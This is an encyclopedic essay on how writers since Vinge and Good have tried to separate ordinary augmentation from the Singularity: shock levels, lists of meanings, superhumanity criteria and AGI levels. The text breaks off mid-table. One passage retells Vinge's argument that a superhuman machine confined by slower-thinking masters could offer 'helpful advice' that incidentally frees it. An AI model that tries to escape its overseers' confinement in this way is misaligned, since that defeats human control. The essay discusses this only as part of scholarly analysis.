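# Where Augmentation Ends and the Singularity Begins: Proposed Criteria and Classification Schemes

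## The question and the terms needed to follow it

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a proposed transition, caused by technology, after which human affairs would no longer continue as before. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named it in the early 1980s. Most accounts since then tie it to superintelligence, meaning an intellect well beyond the best human minds across nearly all intellectual work. Writing, slide rules and computers all extend what people can do while people still do the thinking and deciding. This is usually called augmentation. Writers on the subject have never settled which technologies would only augment people and which would bring about the Singularity.

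In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation, even one off the network, "could probably max any written intelligence test in existence". Measured by tests, then, the pair was already superhuman. Yet Vinge clearly did not think the Singularity had arrived, since he wrote in the same paper that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. This raises the question of why such a pair did not already count as the Singularity.

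He gave no direct answer, but several are possible. Written tests may measure the wrong thing, and a perfect score cannot show how far above the scale a mind lies. The workstation may only have calculated while the person did the thinking. The pair may have fallen short because it could not produce a better pair, which would then produce a better one again. Another possible answer is that 1994 was much like 1993, and people could still make plans for it. These answers concern different properties, and a technology can easily have one of them without the rest.

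### Where the idea came from

People worried about the speed of technology before there were computers. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration", as *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts. The word "singularity" entered the discussion in Ulam's (1958) obituary of a fellow mathematician, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how technology kept advancing faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living in the familiar way.

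Vinge later quoted this as a paraphrase of von Neumann, but Ulam describes the conversation in one sentence and does not say whether he or von Neumann used the phrase. That sentence directly follows a remark by von Neumann that people might one day lose interest in abstract science, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one which "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself intellectual work, he reasoned, so such a machine could design others better than itself. He argued that this would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion" and that human minds would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need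 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition that quotations sometimes omit. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before 2000.

Good wrote "unquestionably", but a machine that can design a better machine might do so slowly, or make it only slightly better. A self-improvement loop is the process he had in mind, in which a technology makes a better version of itself and that version does the same. The intelligence explosion is the runaway growth he expected from this loop.

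Vinge combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with Ulam's term "singularity". In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a panel in 1982. He then published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The longer paper was a talk at a symposium that, according to NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) record, was meant to stimulate thinking about the exploration of space over the next thousand years. Vinge told the audience that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

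He also differed from von Neumann, who he thought still had normal progress in mind, and wrote, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhumanity, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

Vinge attached other properties to that definition. He expected progress to become much more rapid once greater-than-human minds were driving it, and he saw no reason why those minds would not create still more intelligent ones on a still shorter time scale. He called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded", which makes it a prediction horizon, a point beyond which present-day people cannot usefully foresee events. In a remark that Kevin Kelly recorded and Elon University reprints, Vinge described his claim as "very narrow": machines as smart as people would soon lead to smarter ones.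 But he then explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable" past that point. The name therefore refers to the unpredictability that superhuman minds would cause, rather than to the minds themselves. Vinge expected the two to arrive together, so he had no need to say which would define the singularity if only one occurred.

The same looseness turns up in talk about current AI, where the black hole image has changed meaning. In 1983 Vinge compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole because nobody could understand what lay there. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes two more recent uses of the image. In February 2025 Elon Musk said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and that June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said we were "past the event horizon". The paper takes the event horizon as a metaphor for a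 point of no return, when a system can improve itself autonomously, and asks whether AI has really reached it. The quotations don't show whether Musk and Altman disagree about the state of AI or only about where the horizon lies.

In mathematics, "singularity" has a stricter sense, in which a quantity grows past every finite level before some finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the conditions under which improvement in steps would do this. Let the *n*th generation of a technology take time Tₙ and raise its level by ΔAₙ. A singularity occurs exactly when the sum of the Tₙ converges and the sum of the ΔAₙ diverges to infinity. Suppose the first generation takes a year, each later one takes half as long as the one before, and each doubles the level. Infinitely many generations then fit inside two years, and the level passes every finite number within that time.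 If every generation takes one year instead, there is no singularity, however large the growth per generation.

Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, noted that the Singularity is "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". He took from mathematics the idea that the rules profoundly change, and from physics the idea that what comes after is less knowable than what followed earlier advances.

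### Four routes, two of them through ordinary products

Vinge listed four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and the people using them might "wake up" together. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that one could reasonably consider the users superhumanly intelligent. And biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

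Pure AI is a recognisable research project with a recognisable goal, whereas companies build networks and interfaces for everyday reasons and sell them to offices. Vinge grouped work on networks and interfaces as intelligence amplification (IA), which means reaching superhuman intelligence by joining people to computers and networks, without building a separate machine mind. He observed that IA was already advancing on its own and that its developers mostly did not realise they were working on it. His suggested projects included software for group work, decision-support systems, portable access to networks and chess tournaments open to human-computer teams. He thought the Internet was moving fastest of all and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". He also guessed that IA was much easier to achieve than pure AI, since the hardest development problems are already solved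 in humans.

The phrase has an older and rather different use. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, noted that people had commanded physical power far beyond that of their own muscles for over a century, and asked why they should not build machines whose "synthetic" intellectual powers likewise surpassed those of the brain. Ashby's amplifier was a machine for solving problems beyond the human intellect, whereas Vinge treated the person as part of the system.

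Good and Vinge drew the line between augmentation and the singularity in different places. Like Vinge, Good expected great things from people and machines in close partnership, and he passed on a 1946 suggestion by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". But Good thought this partnership would produce the best intellectual feats only until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, while Vinge thought the partnership could itself lead to the singularity.

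If he was right, nobody can find the line from a product's purpose or its makers' intentions. He also didn't say how much amplification is enough. He wrote that whenever people get better at finding information and passing it on, they have "in some sense" achieved an increase over natural intelligence. Taken literally, that includes the telephone and the public library. The phrase "so intimate that" sets a threshold of sorts, but it gives no way to tell when an interface has reached it.

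### What a classification scheme has to supply

A scheme that separates Singularity-level technologies from augmentation needs a criterion, a threshold, and a reason why crossing the threshold matters. The criterion is the property used to classify a technology, and the threshold is how much of that property it must have to count as Singularity-level. Without the reason, the threshold is arbitrary. For example, a fire code might put extra rules on buildings taller than a fire engine's ladder can reach. The criterion is height, the threshold is the ladder's reach, and the reason is that firefighters outside cannot get to anyone above it.

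People can share a criterion and still disagree sharply about the threshold. Good's own threshold changed over fourteen years. Good (1951), in a review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, guessed that a machine would go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, put the explosion at the point where a machine is "good enough" to design an even better one. By 1965, his definition required a machine far beyond every human at every intellectual activity. All three thresholds concern what machines must be able to do before they surpass us, but a machine could write its own programs long before it could write better poetry than any living person.

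The phrase "smarter than a human" has the same problem. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out that the usual arguments do not specify which human level a machine must exceed before growth runs away, and wondered if it might be that of the smartest person who ever lived. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of singularity. In the "weak" kind, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, so whether it has happened depends on how one measures each. In the "strong" kind, machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. The strong definition removes the need to agree on a threshold, because the curve passes all of them, but no actual machine could be observed to meet it.

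The choice of criterion also determines which disagreements matter. Vinge distinguished a hard takeoff, in which the transition takes days or hours, from a soft takeoff, which takes years. Later writers often stretch the terms to months and decades. Both kinds of takeoff count as a singularity if the criterion is a superhuman mind, but a soft takeoff might not if the criterion is speed.

Good's reason was that people would not need to invent anything more beyond the threshold. Vinge's reason concerned who is in charge. He argued that Good's machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

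Much of the literature instead classifies the meanings of the word "Singularity". Amnon Eden's *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) finds that all careful accounts of a Singularity by the mid-21st century share superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, where a discontinuity is a step in some measure much larger than its earlier trend would predict. These features help a reader work out what an author means, but judging the case of the PhD and the workstation would also require knowing how much acceleration and how large a step are needed. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) defines the Singularity as a period of greatly accelerated advance that changes the human condition within a timeframe relevant to one person's lifespan. Because this definition describes a period, it cannot be true or false of any single invention, and applying it to one requires forecasting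 whether the invention would bring such a period about.

### Seven test cases

Applying a criterion to a case its author did not consider can expose problems with it. Each of these cases is difficult for at least one proposed criterion.

- Written language gave people a memory outside their heads and let them pass knowledge to strangers. Anyone who agrees with Vinge that better access to information is an increase over natural intelligence has to explain why the first scribes did not start a Singularity.
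- A researcher with a 1993 workstation is hard for anyone who would measure superhuman intelligence by test scores.
- A large company can design an airliner, which none of its employees could do alone. Vinge proposed treating a networked team as a "combination organism", and his second route counts a network together with its users. Those who accept that need some ground for leaving out the company.
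- A superhuman chess program beats every human at a game people once took as a mark of high intellect. It troubles those who ask for "better than any human" without specifying at how many things. Good had already warned that much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, so that a program might look imaginative even to the person who wrote it.
- Molecular manufacturing without superhuman minds would mean building goods molecule by molecule, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in the 1980s, with humans still the cleverest beings around. It could upend economies and governments. That is awkward for Vinge, who made superhumanity the essence of the Singularity but conveyed its importance by the size of the change.
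- A human mind copied into a computer and sped up is an instance of what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a mind of human quality that runs much faster. At his illustrative speed-up of a million, it would live through a year in about 32 seconds. It would also have no idea that the original could not have had, given long enough, so it divides people who think a faster mind is a better one from people who do not.
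- An AI that designs its successors unaided is the engine of Good's explosion. But the description leaves open how clever it is at anything else and how long each generation takes. If every successor took ten years and came out one percent better, someone who makes the self-improvement loop the criterion would have to decide whether the loop is enough by itself.

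## Lists of meanings and ladders of levels, 1998 to 2016

Finney (1998) and other subscribers to the Extropians' email list argued about Vinge's Singularity for two weeks that September. The Extropians were technological optimists, keen on life extension and artificial intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson had tried to limit the discussion to Vinge's version because people kept bringing in their own, but he soon complained that they still did. He wrote that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. After Vinge joined in, Hanson decided that Vinge meant only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

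Over the next eighteen years, several writers tried to clear up the confusion by listing what people meant by the word. Only some of those meanings help in judging a particular technology.

### Two early lists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the shortest list. Bostrom (1998), in *Singularity and Predictability*, separated three things that "the singularity" might refer to:

- Verticality is a point in time at which the speed of technological development "becomes extremely great".
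- Superintelligence is "the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence".
- Unpredictability, or the prediction horizon, is a point in time "beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom's Superintelligence is an event. The word "artificial" seems to exclude people whose minds improve through biology or better interfaces, two of Vinge's four routes, though Bostrom did allow that the first superintelligences might be uploads, human minds copied into computers.

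Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If progress became extremely fast and someone built a superhuman AI, but people could still foresee much of what came next, then either there would be no singularity, or there would be one and Vinge would have been wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", though one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other. The choice matters more for classifying technologies, because only one of the eight possible combinations of true and false claims meets a definition that requires all three, while seven meet a definition that requires at least one.

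Bostrom's verdicts on two cases suggest that he relied on the speed of change. If people had molecular manufacturing without superintelligence, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because complex machines would still be hard to design and it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. If they had superintelligence without molecular manufacturing, he thought there might still be a singularity, since important features of the world could change in a very short time. Vinge would also have ruled out a singularity from manufacturing alone, but because humans would still be the most intelligent beings. If better design software cut those several years to a month without creating anything more intelligent than humans, only Vinge's reason would still apply.

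At about the same time, Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up a different list of three meanings, which the writer Damien Broderick reported. In the Transcension, people change "by augmentation or uploading" into something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg here treats augmentation as a way of reaching the Singularity, whereas most writers contrast the two. The Inflexion Point is where progress, after speeding up along an S-shaped curve, starts to slow. The Prediction Horizon, or Wall, is the date after which people cannot predict or understand much of what is going on.

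Only the Prediction Horizon is also on Bostrom's list. The Transcension concerns what people become, which Bostrom left out. It is easily mistaken for the Prediction Horizon because both involve a future nobody can picture. Broderick thought the resemblance came from our ignorance. A future may be too strange to foresee even if nobody in it rewrites the laws of physics. Sandberg thought the Transcension was the most dangerous of his three versions because people tended to stop thinking when they reached the idea, much as a believer might stop at the will of God.

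### Schools that agree until someone states them strongly

In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted theories of the Singularity, rather than definitions, into three schools. He gave each school a moderate "core claim" and a more ambitious "strong claim".

- **Accelerating Change**, the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, has as its core claim that technological change feeds on itself, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and people can therefore predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.
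- **Event Horizon**, Vinge's school, has as its core claim that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that only a mind as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, which makes the future after its creation absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion**, the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself, has as its core claim that minds smarter than any human would use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. The strong claim is that each improvement would set off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

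The three core claims support each other, but the strong claims tend to conflict. Yudkowsky's example was someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can make such predictions. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress would speed up once faster minds were doing the research. For instance, if AI passed the human level in 2045, a doubling every two years would give 27 doublings by 2099. Machine researchers who needed only a week for each doubling would finish all 27 in about six months.

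The strong Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion claims are also incompatible. The Intelligence Explosion claim, that the chain reaction will produce minds vastly more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits, is itself a prediction about the world after the first superhuman mind.

So a list of several features of the Singularity may be consistent only if the features are vague. Very fast but perfectly smooth technological progress would confirm the strong form of Accelerating Change and count against the strong forms of the other two.

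### The inflection point

Yudkowsky left out many other definitions because they lacked "separate premises and conclusions". His example was the old Extropian FAQ, which defined the Singularity as the inflection point, when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked what made this point in history interesting apart from its definition and what would follow from it, and he thought that without an answer a definition was not even a thesis.

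He was only half right about the FAQ, at least judging by a surviving copy whose wording differs from his quotation. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, does give premises. A new technology such as agriculture lets the population grow, and a larger population has more brains to work on the next technology, so progress accelerates. Eventually it must slow as it nears fundamental limits such as the speed of light. Progress must therefore be fastest at some point, which they call singular because it happens once in human history.

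They don't specify any consequence of being at the peak. Almost anything that speeds up and later slows down, including a child's growth, has a moment of fastest change. The peak could be mild, or it could already have passed unnoticed.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Sandberg writes the simplest equation for an S-shaped curve as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is how much people know, K is everything there is to know, X′ is the speed at which knowledge grows, and r is a constant that sets the pace. If K is 100 and r is 0.001, people add 0.9 units a year when they know 10, 2.5 when they know 50, and 0.9 again when they know 90. Growth peaks at the halfway mark, which is the inflection point, so finding that point in advance requires knowing how much there is to know.

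The peak also depends on how one measures progress. In percentage terms, growth in this example is 9% a year at 10 units, 5% at 50 and 1% at 90, so it slows from the start. No particular technology appears in the equation, so any technology engineers were working on at the halfway mark would belong to the Singularity.

### Nine meanings, or three at once

By 2010 Sandberg's list had grown from three meanings to nine, which he lettered A to I. Five of them are close to ideas already on the earlier lists: accelerating change (A), the intelligence explosion (C), the emergence of superintelligence (D), the prediction horizon (E) and the inflexion point (H). The other four need some explanation:

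- Self-improving technology (B) means that better technology lets people develop new and better technology faster. It needn't involve intelligent machines.
- A phase transition (F) is a shift to a new form of organisation. AI might succeed humanity, or people might become parts of a larger organism, somewhat as single cells became parts of animals.
- A complexity disaster (G) happens when a more interconnected world brings greater payoffs but also becomes less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently.
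- Infinite progress (I) is the mathematical kind of singularity, applied to the rate of progress in some domain. Sandberg thought that few people, if any, considered this plausible.

Sandberg also distinguished a local singularity, in which one entity or small group gains great capability, from a global one that involves the whole economy. Either could be fast or slow, on timescales from those of computers to those of history. These differences are probably why people in these debates so often misunderstand each other. Two people may both say "intelligence explosion" when one is imagining a change in a single laboratory's machine over a weekend and the other a change in the world economy over a century.

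He then reduced the nine to three groups, crediting Bostrom and Yudkowsky: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and "intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence". The last joins a process to its product, which Bostrom had not done. Either can occur without the other. An AI that improves itself very slowly is in a self-improvement loop but may never improve much. A superhuman mind that nobody, itself included, knows how to improve would be superintelligence without an explosion. The list of nine is more useful here for sorting technologies than the list of three.

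Amnon Eden instead combined superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity, the three features he found in all careful accounts, into one definition. Eden (2016), in *The Technological Singularity*, traced this definition to the introduction of *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2013 book of essays. His superintelligence can be artificial or posthuman, and it exceeds human intelligence by so much that IQ scores become meaningless. A perfect IQ test score would therefore not be enough for Vinge's researcher with a workstation to qualify as superintelligent.

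The other two features, acceleration and discontinuity, are defined more loosely. Acceleration can refer to intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output or the timing of evolutionary milestones, and these need not accelerate together. Discontinuity covers a turning point in history, a horizon that people cannot see past, and a point of no return. Eden allowed it to last from a few hours to decades, but a change that takes decades is hard to call sudden, even if it may well be a turning point.

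Sandberg's simplest model, the "linear takeover", is also awkward for Eden. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If humans are at 100 and machines start at 10 and gain 3 a year, the machines draw level in year 30 and reach 190 in year 60. They might seem to leap ahead, because people notice differences in intelligence more near the human level than far below it, but their progress has not accelerated. Sandberg counts this as a possible singularity of types D and F, but it is not a singularity under Eden's definition. Eden could reply that a sketch like this is not a careful account of the mid-century Singularity, though that reply would depend heavily on what counts as careful.

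The table below roughly matches each list to the closest of Sandberg's nine meanings. The last column shows whether a meaning can distinguish one technology from another.

| Sandberg, 2010 | Bostrom, 1998 | Sandberg, 1990s | Yudkowsky, 2007 | Eden, 2016 | Tests a technology? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Verticality | – | Accelerating Change | Acceleration | No, describes a period |
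| B. Self-improving technology | – | – | Part of Accelerating Change | – | Yes, but nearly everything passes |
| C. Intelligence explosion | – | – | Intelligence Explosion | – | Yes |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Superintelligence | – | Part of Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion | Superintelligence | Yes |
| E. Prediction horizon | Unpredictability | Prediction Horizon | Event Horizon | Part of Discontinuity | No, describes a period |
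| F. Phase transition | – | Transcension | Part of Event Horizon | Discontinuity | Only indirectly |
| G. Complexity disaster | – | – | – | – | No, describes a period |
| H. Inflexion point | – | Inflexion Point | Rejected | – | No, describes a period |
| I. Infinite progress | – | – | – | – | No, describes a period |

The emergence of superintelligence is the most direct test, since one can at least try to compare a machine with the best human minds. The test of self-improving technology is too easy to pass. Engineers used the workstations of 1993 to design their replacements, and a machinist can use a lathe to cut parts for a better lathe. The intelligence explosion is a stricter test because the smarter system has to do the improving itself.

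When "Singularity" means a period, it is hard to say which technology caused it. The Extropian FAQ, for example, starts the feedback loop with agriculture. If farming, writing and everything invented since jointly produced the acceleration, calling the result a Singularity does not identify the technology responsible.

Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, suggested a partial solution to this problem. In many models of growth, even slightly increasing returns, where doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, can lead to radical growth. Finding such feedback loops might therefore reveal an accelerating-change singularity while it was still emerging. The models also suggest that growth would become extremely rapid if "mental capital", whether human or artificial, were cheap to copy. This condition can be applied to a single technology. A human mind running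 on a computer would probably meet it. A chess program costs even less to copy, but its copies can only play chess, so the condition would also have to specify how much of a mind the copies must contain.

### A ladder from everyday life to the Singularity

In 1999, Yudkowsky had already put ordinary technology and the Singularity on one scale, which none of these lists does. His Future Shock Levels run from SL0 to SL4, and each level pairs some technologies with the people who can contemplate them calmly.

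| Level | Examples | Who is comfortable with it |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | Most people, including journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to be a hundred | Scientists, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, interplanetary exploration, major genetic engineering | The average science-fiction fan |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading, minor intelligence enhancement | Extropians and other transhumanists |
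| SL4 | The Singularity, planet-sized computers, ultraintelligence, complete mental revision | Singularitarians, who hope to bring the Singularity about |

The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended the scale to its readers and told them to look for the level they could face with "calm acceptance". They had probably found their level if the lower ones seemed boring and the higher ones "flaky". Yudkowsky used levels because he thought it was hard to introduce people to an idea more than one level above their own. The institute noted that careful wording could help move people up the scale.

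The ladder therefore has a criterion, thresholds and a reason for them, but the reason concerns how to talk to people. A technology can change level without itself changing. In vitro fertilisation alarmed many people when it first succeeded in 1978, but most people now take it for granted, and Broderick later put the share of children conceived that way at about 1 percent. Superintelligent machines would likewise drop from SL4 to SL0 if enough films left the whole public calm about them, even if no one had built one yet.

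People soon used the levels to measure other things. Someone on a mailing list suggested that New Agers would score high. Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that the scale measured what people could take in stride, not what they knew about. He put New Agers at around SL −3 because pyramids still impressed them. He also admitted that almost everyone was using the levels for what fascinated people, and thought he should probably revise the page to match.

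Being comfortable with an idea is also different from believing it. One commenter on the LessWrong post *shock levels are point estimates*, a former Singularitarian, could happily discuss the wildest scenario without expecting it to happen. Someone's shock level is therefore poor evidence of what they predict.

Still, the step from SL3 to SL4 falls close to where Vinge drew his line, with nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI below it and ultraintelligence above. The ladder is less useful for classifying improvements to human minds. "Minor intelligence enhancement" is at SL3 and "complete mental revision" is at SL4, but Yudkowsky did not say how much enhancement separates the two.

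## The first criterion: a mind more capable than any human

By this criterion, a technology is Singularity-level if it produces a mind more capable than any human mind. Anything less is augmentation, however rich or powerful it makes people. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence" in a text reposted on a blog as *What is the Singularity?* (2010). The institute thought faster minds and self-improving minds would probably come too, but it considered the arrival of a smarter mind the key moment. A single mind "significantly beyond the humanly possible level" would be enough.

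### Why minds and not machines in general

The best argument for this criterion is that human minds designed every earlier tool. The institute noted that human brains did not change between the fifteenth century and the twentieth, so the same kind of mind produced the printing press and the computer. It dated the last real improvement in intelligence to about a hundred thousand years ago and credited that improvement with all human progress since. A technology that improved on human intelligence would change the kind of mind that invents things, which no invention has yet done.

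Vinge made a similar argument from evolution. Animals can adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected an equally wide gap between superhuman minds and humans. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, listed fire, agriculture and the printing press as possible comparisons, but thought the rise of humankind was perhaps the closest.

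But people with modern brains took most of those hundred thousand years to invent farming, so better brains did not transform the world quickly by themselves. If one superhuman mind is enough for a Singularity, then a Singularity could occur and change very little for a long time. A defender of this criterion could reply that the new mind would start with our libraries and laboratories, while the first modern humans started with stone tools. That seems right, but then much of the effect would come from the mind's surroundings.

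Vinge also argued that progress would run out without superhuman minds. His remark about a glut of technical riches refers to *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which Gunther Stent predicted an end of progress. In Vinge's version, computer hardware stops improving because the design work has become too complex for people to automate. Machines process signals superbly, but nothing "wakes up". Vinge thought people would probably see this period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. According to Vinge, Stent himself had accepted that transhuman intelligence would be enough to overturn his forecast.

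In 1998 Vinge applied this reasoning to molecular manufacturing. He agreed with Bostrom that it would not bring a singularity without superintelligence, and he expected the design problems to become so complex that overall progress would level off.

But Bostrom also believed that molecular manufacturing would lead to superintelligence fairly soon. Engineers could use it to build computers more powerful than a brain, and then train or evolve an artificial mind on them, or copy outstanding human brains and speed up the copies. Molecular manufacturing might then be the main cause of a superhuman mind without being one itself. If causing one is enough to meet the criterion, computer chips and the electricity grid are Singularity-level too. The criterion only separates technologies if it applies to whatever the superhuman mind itself is made of.

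### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge introduced weak and strong superhumanity while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge called this advantage in speed weak superhumanity. Such a mind would do about 19,000 years of thinking in one week of outside time, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out in a few weeks.

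To explain strong superhumanity, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after "a thousand years of doggy living". He thought the result might be different if the dog's mind were first "cleverly rewired". A strongly superhuman mind would therefore need a better design, and running it faster could then extend its abilities. Vinge found it hard to describe such a mind precisely, but he guessed that it could communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and that pieces of its ego could be copied and merged.

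Speed alone would not be enough for a dog, but people are not obviously in the same position. A sped-up human could keep notes and study neuroscience, which a dog cannot, and in 19,000 years might well find theories that no ordinary person would live long enough to find. Whether the sped-up human is more capable than any ordinary one depends on how much time each gets. The fast mind wins easily if both have a year, but it may have no advantage if the ordinary human can take as long as necessary.

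In 1998, Vinge wrote that sped-up copies of human minds, if they were all we had, "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even immortality would not take them past the limits they started with. Outsiders, though, would still face "a form of superhumanity". He also denied that he had dismissed Bostrom's scenario of copied minds. He therefore seems to have counted such copies as a Singularity, though a lesser one than he had in mind.

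Max More, a philosopher who took part in the same discussion, was less impressed by speed, because a very fast human mind would still have to wait for experimental results and for slower people to cooperate. He thought that a few such minds would make little difference to the world, and that millions of them working together would bring swift improvements but no radical break. This counts against weak superhumanity only if a Singularity must have large effects, and not if a superhuman mind is sufficient by definition.

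### Two claims and three futures

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them before joining the argument on the Extropians' email list. There he reduced his position to two claims, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He said these claims left the form of the post-human world entirely open.

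For planning purposes, Vinge divided the future into three possibilities: no Singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. In his 2005 talk, he suggested that a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors, while people might disagree about when a soft one had begun or ended. The "no Singularity" category is untidy because he included in it a Singularity that "is not recognizable", though a superhuman mind would still be superhuman if nobody recognised it. When he tried to rank the possibilities, he put a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity second, because he thought people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

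Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge's concept and analysis were specific enough for a focused discussion. He complained that the concept did not include Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon superhumans would arrive and how fast things would change afterwards, and that Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend those opinions.

A criterion for classifying technologies doesn't need dates or speeds, though Hanson was right that nobody can check a forecast without them. It does need to define what makes a mind superhuman, and Vinge's two claims are also vague about this. They don't specify which things a mind must do better than people, or how much better it must do them.

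### How far above the human level

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to fix the second of these. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

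Chalmers stipulated that extra speed, with no other relevant change, does not count as extra intelligence. A sped-up copy of an average person would therefore be AI but not AI+, and even a copy of the most intelligent person alive would only equal the original. Vinge's weak superhumanity is not superhuman on this scale. Chalmers thought that sped-up copies might help to create AI+ sooner, but the improvement would have to come from something other than copying.

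He also fixed the human baseline at current standards, much as Vinge's 2005 talk refers to intellect that surpasses "present-day humans". Without a fixed baseline, a drug that doubled everyone's intelligence would not make anyone more intelligent than a human, because the human level would have risen too.

The comparison with a mouse sets a threshold for AI++, but its location depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some scale and the most intelligent human scores 100. If "as far beyond" means an equal difference, AI++ begins at 199. If it means an equal ratio, AI++ begins at 10,000. Chalmers recognised a related problem with his argument for an intelligence explosion, which could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled version of it. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence reasonably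 well. Those intuitions are probably good enough to rank a mouse below a person, but we can hardly use them to choose between 199 and 10,000.

The levels also depend on intelligence being a single quantity. This assumption is fairly useful for humans, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Chalmers warned that such correlations need not hold in artificial systems. He showed how to restate his argument in terms of specific abilities, such as programming or a particular kind of reasoning, and observed that people care about the Singularity because of what might happen to abilities such as doing science or creating weapons. But if intelligence is not a single quantity, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no clear meaning for a machine that is better than us at some things and worse at others.

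### How many activities, and compared with whom

Good's definition avoids this difficulty by requiring the machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities. That excludes chess programs, but it would also exclude a machine that outdid everyone at everything except writing limericks. His phrase "any man however clever" is also ambiguous. The machine might have to be better overall than each individual person, or it might have to beat the best person at each activity. The second standard, which no human comes close to meeting, would require it to beat the world champion at chess and a great novelist at writing novels.

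Morris and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind proposed a more graduated scheme in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the range of abilities that a person has. The scheme rates performance separately from generality, so a system can excel at one thing without counting as generally excellent. Its lowest level for an AI system is Emerging, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The higher levels compare a system with skilled adults, and the blog Zbigatron reproduces the paper's examples of narrow systems at each of these levels.

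| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
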